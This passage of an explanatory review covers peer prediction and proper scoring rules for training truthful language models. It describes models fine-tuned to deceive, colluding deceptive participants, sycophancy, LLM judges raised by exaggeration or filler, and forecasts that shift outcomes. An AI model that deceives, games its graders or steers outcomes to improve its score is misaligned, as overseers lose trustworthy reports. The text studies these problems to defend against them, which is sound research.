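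Miller and his co-authors turn Ann's report into a forecast of Ben's. "Tails" becomes a 38% forecast that Ben will report tails, and "heads" becomes a 22% forecast (16/74). Ann's payment is based on the logarithmic score, with the sign reversed so that higher is better:

ln P(Ben's report | Ann's report) − ln P(Ben's report).

The second term is the score of someone who has not heard from Ann and gives tails a 26% chance. If Ben is honest and Ann has seen tails, she gains 0.037 on average by reporting tails and loses 0.036 by reporting heads. She should report tails even though Ben probably saw heads, because her seeing tails makes it more likely that he did too.

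This version has two weaknesses. The organiser must know the probabilities in advance, as Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, and saying heads every time is still an equilibrium. Saying heads every time earns Ann ln(0.784/0.74) = 0.057 per toss, more than four times the 0.013 she averages by being honest.

### Making empty agreement worthless

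Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, removes the need to know the probabilities. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer scores higher if it is more common than the respondents predicted.

A geometry puzzle shows how this can favour a correct minority. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many times does it rotate? The obvious answer is 3, but the correct answer is 4. Qiu, Carroll and Allen, who use the puzzle in a talk on peer prediction, mention that it appeared in the 1982 SAT, an American college entrance exam, and that the examiners got it wrong. Suppose 70% of a group answer 3 and expect 95% of people to say the same. The other 30% answer 4 but expect 80% to say 3, because they can see the trap. Prelec's information score for an answer is

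ln(actual share / geometric mean of the predicted shares).

The answer 4 has an actual share of 30% and a predicted share of 7.6%, so it scores about 1.4. The answer 3 scores about −0.25. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. If everyone gives the same answer and predicts that everyone will, both parts are zero.

Multi-task methods instead use patterns across many questions. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a payment based on a determinant. Suppose Ann and Ben report on 100 tosses. The organiser multiplies the number of tosses on which both said heads by the number on which both said tails, then subtracts the product of the counts for the two kinds of disagreement. Honest reports give about 58 × 10 − 16 × 16 = 324. If both always say heads, the result is 100 × 0 − 0 × 0 = 0. The full payment multiplies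 the results from two separate sets of tasks, which keeps it from being negative on average.

Neither method distinguishes the truth from its exact opposite. If Ann and Ben both swap heads and tails, the determinant is 10 × 58 − 16 × 16, which is still 324. Mytsyk and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the Bayesian truth serum with yes-or-no questions. As with contrast-consistent search, something outside the score has to determine whether the answers are true or reversed.

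### Source, target and expert

Language models write paragraphs, so nobody can draw up a table of every pair of reports. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use another language model, which they call the expert, to supply the probabilities. Several participant models answer the same question. One participant is the source, whose answer is being scored, and another is the target. The expert calculates the probability of the target's exact text twice, once with the source's answer in the prompt and once without it. The source earns

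log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

The participants take turns in both roles, and each one's scores as a source are added up. In one example, about the law of evidence, one participant's answer lowered the expert's log-probability for the other's answer from −309.0 to −325.4, so the source lost 16.4 points. The prompt also includes both participants' answers to three earlier questions, so the expert can learn how their answers are related. Internal coherence maximization also rewards answers for predicting one another, but it uses a single model to label everything.

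The main theorem assumes that each participant privately holds an answer, that participants and experts agree on the joint probabilities of these answers, and that all of them maximise their expected payment. Under these assumptions, honesty (reporting what one believes, whether or not it is true) is an equilibrium. No participant gains by misreporting if the others are honest, and an expert paid by the logarithmic score does best by giving its real probabilities. No other equilibrium pays more, because an honest source earns on average the mutual information between its answer and the target's, and altering an answer cannot add information about the target. However, some alterations lose no information, so a group that systematically inverts its answers can earn just as much if the expert knows how to interpret them.

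A second theorem allows participants and experts to disagree about the probabilities, provided that their views come from the same distribution and their disagreement is bounded. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts. For a question with four possible answers, a tolerance of 0.1 in the payment, 95% confidence and moderate bounds on disagreement (I₀ + L₀ = 5 in the paper's notation), the formula requires about 3,900 of each. The experiments used at most 16 participants and a handful of experts, so this theorem does not explain their results.

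### Undoing deceptive training

Qiu, Carroll and Allen made Llama 3.1 8B, which began with an accuracy of 50.8%, less truthful by fine-tuning it on 50,000 convincing false answers. They then tried to repair it without using correct answers. Four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from 85 subjects, and SmolLM, a model with only 135 million parameters, served as the expert. For each question, they trained the damaged model to prefer the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one.

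| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after repair | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.1% | 47.7% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

Repair worked less well when either SmolLM or a judge with 7 billion parameters graded the answers directly. Despite its small size, SmolLM could supply a useful peer-prediction reward for questions it mostly could not answer, because it only had to estimate whether one text made another more predictable.

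The test was easy in two respects. Three of the four participants were honest, so a reward for resembling the majority would also have favoured honest answers. The researchers fixed all 120,000 pairs before the repair began, so the model could not discover answers that the expert overrated. The method had little effect on an undamaged Llama, so the results are evidence that it can restore truthful answers, but not that it can teach a model anything new.

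### Why a weaker expert did better

In a separate set of tests, the researchers used honest and deceptive versions of the same model as participants and measured how well the scores distinguished them. Peer prediction resisted deception better as the size gap between the participants and the expert grew, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. A language-model judge that graded the answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. The trend for peer prediction also held with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without any instruction to deceive.

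Qiu, Carroll and Allen compare the expert to a juror. A weak juror relies on the witness more than a capable juror, who can work out most of the answer alone. An honest witness therefore helps a weak juror more, and a dishonest one does more damage, so the difference between the two witnesses' scores is larger.

The trend is less smooth in the detailed results. With Qwen2.5-7B as the participant, the honest version outscored the deceptive one on 80% of questions with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, 44% with a 3-billion one, and 74% with a 7-billion one. In a further test, the correlation between an individual answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 for the 0.5-billion-parameter expert but −0.16 for the 7-billion one, so the larger expert tended to give correct answers lower scores. Direct grading by a 7-billion-parameter judge had a correlation of 0.24.

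How well the scores track accuracy also depends on the subject. Average scores correlated strongly with average accuracy in mathematics (0.80) and biology (0.82), hardly at all in the humanities (0.02), and negatively in general knowledge (−0.56). The researchers recommend trying several experts on tasks with known answers and keeping the best. That is sensible, but it means the method still needs some ground truth, and an expert chosen on mathematics problems may not suit history.

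### Peer elicitation games

Chen, Zhu and colleagues apply the determinant payment to a panel of judges. A generator answers multiple-choice questions, and three models with about 7 billion parameters judge whether each answer is correct. The payments gradually shift how likely each judge is to say "correct" or "incorrect", without changing the models' weights. The judges' majority vote then determines the generator's reward. The table shows accuracy on school science questions (ARC) and exam questions (MMLU and GPQA).

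| Benchmark | Weakest judge alone | Best judge alone | Best rival method | Vote after the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 70.5% | 90.4% | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 57.2% | 82.9% | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU | 42.4% | 62.7% | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA | 15.2% | 17.4% | 18.1% | 22.5% |

The vote beat the best single judge on every benchmark, by 8 points on MMLU. Most of the improvement in individual judges came from the two weaker ones catching up with the strongest. On GPQA, the final accuracy was still below the 25% expected from guessing.

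Chen, Zhu and colleagues prove that honesty is each judge's best strategy whatever the others do. The proof assumes that the tasks are alike, that a judge uses the same strategy on all of them, and that the judges' errors are independent given the truth. They justify independence by noting that the judges run separately, but separately run models can still have learned the same mistakes.

### Errors that every participant shares

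The determinant payment can reward a shared bias more than honest judgement. Suppose half of 100 answers are correct, and two judges are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. If they report honestly, on average they both call 34 answers correct, both call 34 incorrect, and split on the rest, 16 each way. The determinant is 34 × 34 − 16 × 16 = 900. If half the answers are long and both judges instead call exactly those correct, they always agree, and the determinant is 50 × 50 = 2,500. The payment multiplies two such determinants, so judging by length earns almost eight times as much. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that a judge's only information is its private opinion of the answer's correctness. Real judges can also see length, style and political leaning, and may find it easier to agree about those.

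Models do share errors. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested five open models. When more than one of them got the same mathematics problem wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. The researchers also had models choose A, B, C or D in response to strings of random characters, where no choice was correct. The choices of some pairs of models had correlations as high as 0.35.

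They also tested a voting rule based on Prelec's work, which picks the answer that is more popular than the respondents predicted. It did not consistently improve on a single answer. On a small set of yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, the opposite of the rule's answer was right 80% of the time. The rule works only when a minority know the truth and expect the majority to miss it, as with the rolling circle. Language models were better at predicting one another's answers than at finding the right one, and they rarely split into an informed minority and a mistaken majority.

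Agreement between models is more useful when a question has many possible wrong answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement across different models to choose among 12 candidate answers. On the benchmark where this helped most, accuracy was 56.7%, compared with 36.7% for the generating model's own majority vote. The paper attributes the advantage to less correlated errors. Models that get a yes-or-no question wrong must all give the same answer, but a competition problem has thousands of possible wrong answers, so mistaken models are less likely to agree. Lewis made the same point about witnesses, who could have told many different false stories.

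*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller gains in training. Three small models answered each mathematics problem in turn, and the last one, which had seen the earlier answers, supplied the reference. The researchers measured how much each earlier answer raised the probability of the reference, and trained the models more strongly when an answer raised that probability only a little. Accuracy improved by 2.2 to 4.3 points on three tests, and the gains levelled off with repeated training.

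### Collusion and private knowledge

The equilibrium theorems cover the case where one participant deviates while the rest stay honest. Qiu, Carroll and Allen also tested groups of four with different numbers of deceptive participants. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when two or more participants were deceptive. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. The deceptive participants followed the same instruction to deceive but did not coordinate, so deliberate collusion could be harder to resist.

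Another problem is that peer prediction may not reward knowledge that only one participant has. If a model points out an error in a proof that no other model would notice, this does not help the expert predict the other models' answers, and it may even lower the model's score. In debate, by contrast, a critic can win with an objection nobody else would have thought of, if the judge can follow it. The proposed remedy for both problems is a large and varied group, in which no participant can be sure what the others know or will say. According to the slides for the talk, this is more of a heuristic than a robust solution.

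### From an equilibrium to a trained model

An equilibrium theorem shows that honest participants have no reason to change, but it does not show that training will make them honest. In the coin example, suppose that on more than about 23% of tosses Ben says heads regardless of what he saw. Ann then does better under Miller's payment by saying heads even when she has seen tails. This gives Ben more reason to do the same, and the pair can drift to the uninformative equilibrium. Where they end up depends on how honest they were at the start. Chen, Zhu and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the judges begin close to honesty and stay there.

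Mytsyk and colleagues provide the best evidence so far on training with such rewards. They used the Bayesian truth serum to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to give the answer a user seems to want. SmolLM3-3B answered each true-or-false question 64 times, making a prediction each time, and these responses served as the group of respondents. The share of answers that changed under pressure from the user fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Training on correct answers gave similar results.

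Without the reward for accurate predictions, the model came to give the same answer to every question. The Bayesian truth serum gives no reward once all answers agree, but it can reward the common answer while agreement is still growing, because the predictions lag behind and the answer is more common than predicted. The collapsed model also scored well on the sycophancy measure under one of the two prompts because its answers never changed, but its accuracy was close to chance.

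Methods with stronger guarantees did not work better. Robust Bayesian Truth Serum makes honesty an equilibrium for any group of three or more, whereas the original Bayesian Truth Serum requires a large group. Neither of the two robust versions reduced sycophancy significantly, and one appeared to increase it. Peer Truth Serum, which has the weakest guarantee of the methods tested, worked about as well as the original. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that giving higher rewards for rarer answers is what matters, but the robust versions also give noisier rewards, which could explain their failure. Their theory cannot explain why rewarding predictions alone worked nearly as well as the full score.

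The researchers ran each experiment only once, and the effect on true-or-false questions did not carry over well to other models. Of four others, only Phi-3 showed a significant reduction in sycophancy, under one prompt and after the researchers used correct answers to choose which version of the model to keep. They also note that the reward draws out what a model already believes, so a model with false beliefs would keep them.

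## Training and grading with proper scoring rules

Peer prediction can reward an error that every participant shares. A Brier reward penalises such errors because it depends on the correct answer or the eventual outcome. Researchers have used Brier rewards to train models that answer questions and models that forecast events.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a careful solution. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q with each answer and changed the reward to

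1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer, and
−q² for a wrong one.

If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − p) + (p − q)²] = p² − (p − q)².

The model maximizes its expected score by reporting q = p, which makes that score p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The reward for correctness is essential because the Brier term alone can be maximized with wrong answers. If a model states its true probability p of being correct, its expected Brier reward is −p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0 when the answer is certainly wrong or certainly right. The model could therefore get a perfect score by answering every question with nonsense and stating zero confidence. The logarithmic score has a similar problem even when combined with a reward of 1 for correctness. The expected reward is then p +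 p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative when p is below about 0.65, while deliberate nonsense at zero confidence scores 0. Damani and colleagues show that any bounded proper rule avoids this problem if the reward for correctness is large enough.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, which made many of them hard or impossible to answer. The table shows accuracy and calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The last two columns are averages over six other datasets.

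| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, plus a separate model that predicts confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only on correctness was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37. The two figures add up to 1, as they would if the model claimed to be certain of every answer. Prompting it to reason about its uncertainty lowered the error only to 0.34. The Brier reward nearly eliminated the error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point, but much of the error remained on unfamiliar datasets.

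The Brier reward also made the model more consistent. When a model gives different answers to the same question across attempts, its confidence levels should add up to at most 1, because only one answer can be right. On HotpotQA the totals clustered around 1. On the other datasets they exceeded 1, but were closer to it than the totals for the model trained only on correctness. Damani and colleagues warn that the model may still be highly confident in contradictory answers.

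### Forecasters trained on outcomes

The same approach works for predicting events. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions. The model was at least as accurate as OpenAI's o1, a leading reasoning model of the time, and much better calibrated. *FutureWorld* (2026) reports that the training set contained more than 110,000 resolved events.

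That model read news the researchers had collected in advance. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) instead trained a 35-billion-parameter model that did its own searches, using a Brier reward on about 2,100 questions. Its calibration improved by 30% to 40%, and its average number of searches per question fell from 3.8 to 2.25. It outperformed all four frontier models tested with the same tools, including Claude Opus 4.5.

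All strictly proper rules have the same optimum, but training with different ones can produce different forecasters. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained GPT-OSS-120B with five rules on 7,076 questions about news events and tested it on another 965. The table shows three of the rules. Beta(8,8) is a proper rule that gives most weight to errors near 50%.

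| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

In the test, 28.5% of the events happened, so a forecaster who gave 28.5% every time would have had a Brier score of 0.204. The untrained model beat that by 0.018 and the Brier-trained model by 0.039. Much of the gain probably came from learning that most of these events don't happen. The trained models gave low probabilities far more often, but they were only slightly better at ranking events that happened above those that didn't (AUROC).

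This would also explain why Beta(8,8) did worst, since it hardly penalises errors at low probabilities. The logarithmic score penalises them heavily. If an event has a 15% chance, forecasting 5% instead of 15% raises the expected logarithmic penalty by 0.070. If the chance is 55%, forecasting 45% raises it by 0.020. Under the Brier score, both errors raise the expected penalty by 0.01. However, Turtel and colleagues ran most of the conditions only once, and the differences between the Brier and logarithmic rewards are small enough to be chance.

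Outcomes are also a noisy signal. If an event with a 90% chance doesn't happen, a forecast of 0.9 gets a loss of 0.81, while a forecast of 0.1 gets 0.01. Over many such events, the forecast of 0.9 has a much lower average loss, but each training step uses only a few events. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to produce reasoning that rationalises what happened.

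### Whether accuracy and consistency transfer

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a post from the Anthropic AI Safety Fellows program, compares several training signals. It lists seven ways a model can fail to seek the truth, including repeating common wisdom, confirmation bias, sycophancy and inconsistent beliefs. The researchers found workable measures for six of these, trained models to improve on one measure, and tested them on others.

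In about half of these tests, training on one measure had no effect on another or made it worse. Transfer was substantial in only two cases. Training on accuracy in forecasting also made models more consistent, and training on consistency on conceptual questions made them better at clearing up confusion. The second result depends on a language-model judge whose scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.6, and the researchers don't know whether that correlation holds when models are trained against the judge.

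No training signal in this comparison improved accuracy on forecasting questions. Elsewhere in the post, though, reinforcement learning with a Brier reward improved both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, on forecasting questions similar to those used in training. It worked better than fine-tuning on examples, which made calibration worse. The post does not explain why the results differ, but the most likely reason is that the comparison tested models outside the conditions they were trained on.

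The forecasters trained by Chandak and colleagues and by Yuan and colleagues became more consistent even without a consistency penalty, which fits the transfer from accuracy to consistency. Correct probabilities obey the laws of probability, so a forecaster that gets closer to them on every question has less room to contradict itself. Greater consistency doesn't necessarily make a forecaster more accurate, though, because incorrect probabilities can obey the same laws.

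Consistency was more useful as a measure than as a training signal. The researchers extended mutual predictability from yes-or-no labels to written answers. They had a fixed judge model predict each of a chatbot's answers from that chatbot's answers to other questions. Chatbots with more predictable answers tended to rank higher on LMArena, where people vote on which of two chatbots' answers is better. Answer length and style did not explain the correlation.

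The correlation was strongest when the judge was a pretrained model, weaker with a reasoning model, and weakest with an ordinary chat model. As judges got larger, the correlation rose for pretrained models, fell slightly for reasoning models, and fell more steeply for chat models. The researchers suggest that pretraining and reasoning training optimize for truth, whereas chat training optimizes for what people like, so a larger chat model picks up more irrelevant features such as style. But LMArena rankings also reflect what people like, so the correlation doesn't establish that more predictable answers are more often true.

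The researchers say the study is for "stage-setting purposes" and is not conclusive. Its software, introduced in *Gym-Like Environment for LM Truth-Seeking*, is an early test version.

### Proper scores for written answers

A written answer usually contains no probability to score, so *ElicitationGPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) uses a language model to turn the text into a list of judgments. Its main application is a course in which students review one another's homework and the instructor's reviews serve as ground truth.

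The language model first summarises the instructor's reviews of one assignment into a list of points, such as "the base case of the proof is wrong". It then marks whether each instructor review agrees with each point, disagrees, or doesn't mention it. The share that agree is the point's prior probability. The model marks a student's review in the same way, and a proper scoring rule compares the student's marks with the instructor's. If the student doesn't mention a point, this counts as "I don't know", and the rule uses the prior as the student's forecast.

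Suppose 20% of submissions get the base case wrong. A V-shaped rule, which Wu and Hartline use for text, then gives the following scores:

| Student's review | Base case is wrong | Base case is fine |
|---|---|---|
| "It is wrong" | 1 | 0.375 |
| "It is fine" | 0 | 0.625 |
| No mention | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A student who hasn't read the proof expects 0.5 from any of these reviews, so bluffing gains nothing. For example, claiming an error earns 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5 on average. A student who has checked the proof and reports honestly averages 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.7. The rule gives a larger reward for noticing the rarer case because that report is more informative.

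The guarantee requires the language model to reverse a student's meaning less than half the time. It can hold even if the summary points are poorly chosen, though the scores may then measure unimportant things. It also assumes that students either know the answer to a point or know nothing beyond the prior, which excludes partly confident answers such as "the base case is probably fine". Most importantly, the score is proper with respect to the instructor's review, so a student who reports an error the instructor overlooked will lose points.

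In Wu and Hartline's tests, the text scores agreed with the instructor's marks for the reviews better than scores based on the students' numerical ratings did. The text scores also agreed with students' overall course grades better than the instructor's marks did. In *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fit the rule to human marks by choosing the proper rule with the smallest squared difference from those marks. The resulting rule can give important points more weight without giving students a reason to bluff.

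### Agreeing with people and resisting manipulation

An ordinary language-model judge has no such guarantee. In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) call a metric *statistically aligned* if its scores correlate with human ratings, and *strategically aligned* if people can't raise their scores by changing a text without adding relevant information. They tested metrics for both properties on peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. Every metric compared a text with a reference written for the same task.

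To test the second property, they degraded texts, for instance by deleting every other sentence, and checked that the score fell. They also manipulated texts by adding empty filler, exaggerating every claim or rewriting the style, and checked that the score did not rise. The correlations below are averages over the four datasets with suitable human ratings.

| Metric | Correlation with human ratings | Manipulations that raised the score (of 30) | Degradations missed (of 37) |
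|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.48 | 19 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 0.47 | 18 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.44 | 20 | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.42 | 26 | 10 |
| Whole-text matching | 0.14 | 0 | 15 |
| Statement matching | 0.28 | 0 | 3 |

GPT-5-mini had the highest average correlation with human ratings, but 19 of the 30 manipulations raised its scores. Someone who checked only the correlation would choose it, and a policy trained against it could learn to exaggerate instead of improving its answers.

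The statement-matching metric splits the reference into claims and uses a language model to check whether the text supports each one. It then does the same with a reference from an unrelated task and subtracts the second score from the first. A vague sentence such as "the work is well motivated" may support claims in both references, so it adds little to the final score. The metric relies on the same principle as peer prediction, that rewriting a text cannot add information about the reference. But it only estimates that information, so the guarantee is only as good as the estimate. Xu and colleagues distinguish these metrics, which compare one text with another, from proper scoring rules.

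Claude Haiku 4.5 was easy to manipulate as an ordinary judge but not when it supplied the yes-or-no answers for these metrics, so the design evidently matters as well as the model. The zeros in the table are not enough to show that a metric works, because one that gave every text the same score would also resist all 30 manipulations. Whole-text matching, which asks whether two whole texts describe the same item, is uncomfortably close to such a metric, since it missed 15 of the 37 degradations. Statement matching is much better at detecting degradations, but its correlation with human ratings is well below that of the ordinary judges.

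The manipulations were also fixed in advance. Nobody trained a policy to raise the scores, and Xu and colleagues note that such a policy might discover manipulations they didn't test. They recommend adding an adversary that searches for new ones.

### When there is no outcome to score

Proper scoring rules need outcomes, which are missing for many of the questions people most want judges to answer. In science, experiments and working technology can show that an idea is right regardless of what other scientists think. Peer review is more like a learned judge, and the replication crisis showed that researchers can satisfy reviewers with results that don't hold up. Markets reward promising ideas before anyone knows whether they will work, but investors pay because they expect an outcome later. A developer could copy this by rewarding a model for arguments that change the predictions of a forecaster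 trained on outcomes.

The analogy has limits. Mathematics and philosophy have advanced with few experiments, and much scientific progress depends on researchers who care about the problem and report their failures honestly. Rewarding people based on outcomes also gives them a reason to discover the truth, but not necessarily to share it.

Even where outcomes exist, a proper scoring rule only gives a forecaster an incentive to report its actual probability estimates and to learn more. The information behind those estimates has to come from another source, such as pretraining or the searches that Afifi and colleagues let their model run.

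### When the forecast changes the outcome

The proof that the Brier score is proper treats the probability p as fixed. Some forecasts change it. If a trusted forecaster announces that a bank is likely to fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make failure more likely. Suppose the bank fails with probability

f(q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

after a public forecast of q. An honest forecast must match the probability it produces, so that q = f(q). Mathematicians call this a fixed point, and here the only one is 0.5. The expected Brier loss is

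f(q)(1 − f(q)) + (f(q) − q)² = 0.2 + 0.2q(1 − q).

The expected loss is 0.25 at the honest forecast of 0.5, the highest of any forecast. Forecasts of 0 and 1 both have an expected loss of 0.20, even though the bank then fails 20% and 80% of the time respectively. The forecaster loses a little by being dishonest but gains more by making the outcome more predictable. Under the logarithmic score, the best forecasts are about 0.17 and 0.83, which make the bank fail about 30% and 70% of the time.

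The problem can arise under any strictly proper rule, because an honest forecaster's expected score depends on the probability of the event. This dependence rewards a forecaster for knowing more, but also for making events easier to predict. To see why every strictly proper rule has it, suppose a proper rule gave honest forecasters the same expected score, c, whatever the probability. For any given forecast, the expected score is a straight line when plotted against the true probability. Because the rule is proper, that line never rises above c, and it touches c where the true probability equals the forecast. If the forecast is strictly between 0 and 1, the line must therefore be flat, so the forecaster gets c whatever happens and has no reason to be honest.

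Developers can avoid the problem during training by scoring only forecasts that nobody acts on before the outcome. Training on past events, as Turtel and colleagues did, does this automatically because the forecasts come too late to affect the outcomes. The problem can return if developers later train the model on the results of its published forecasts.
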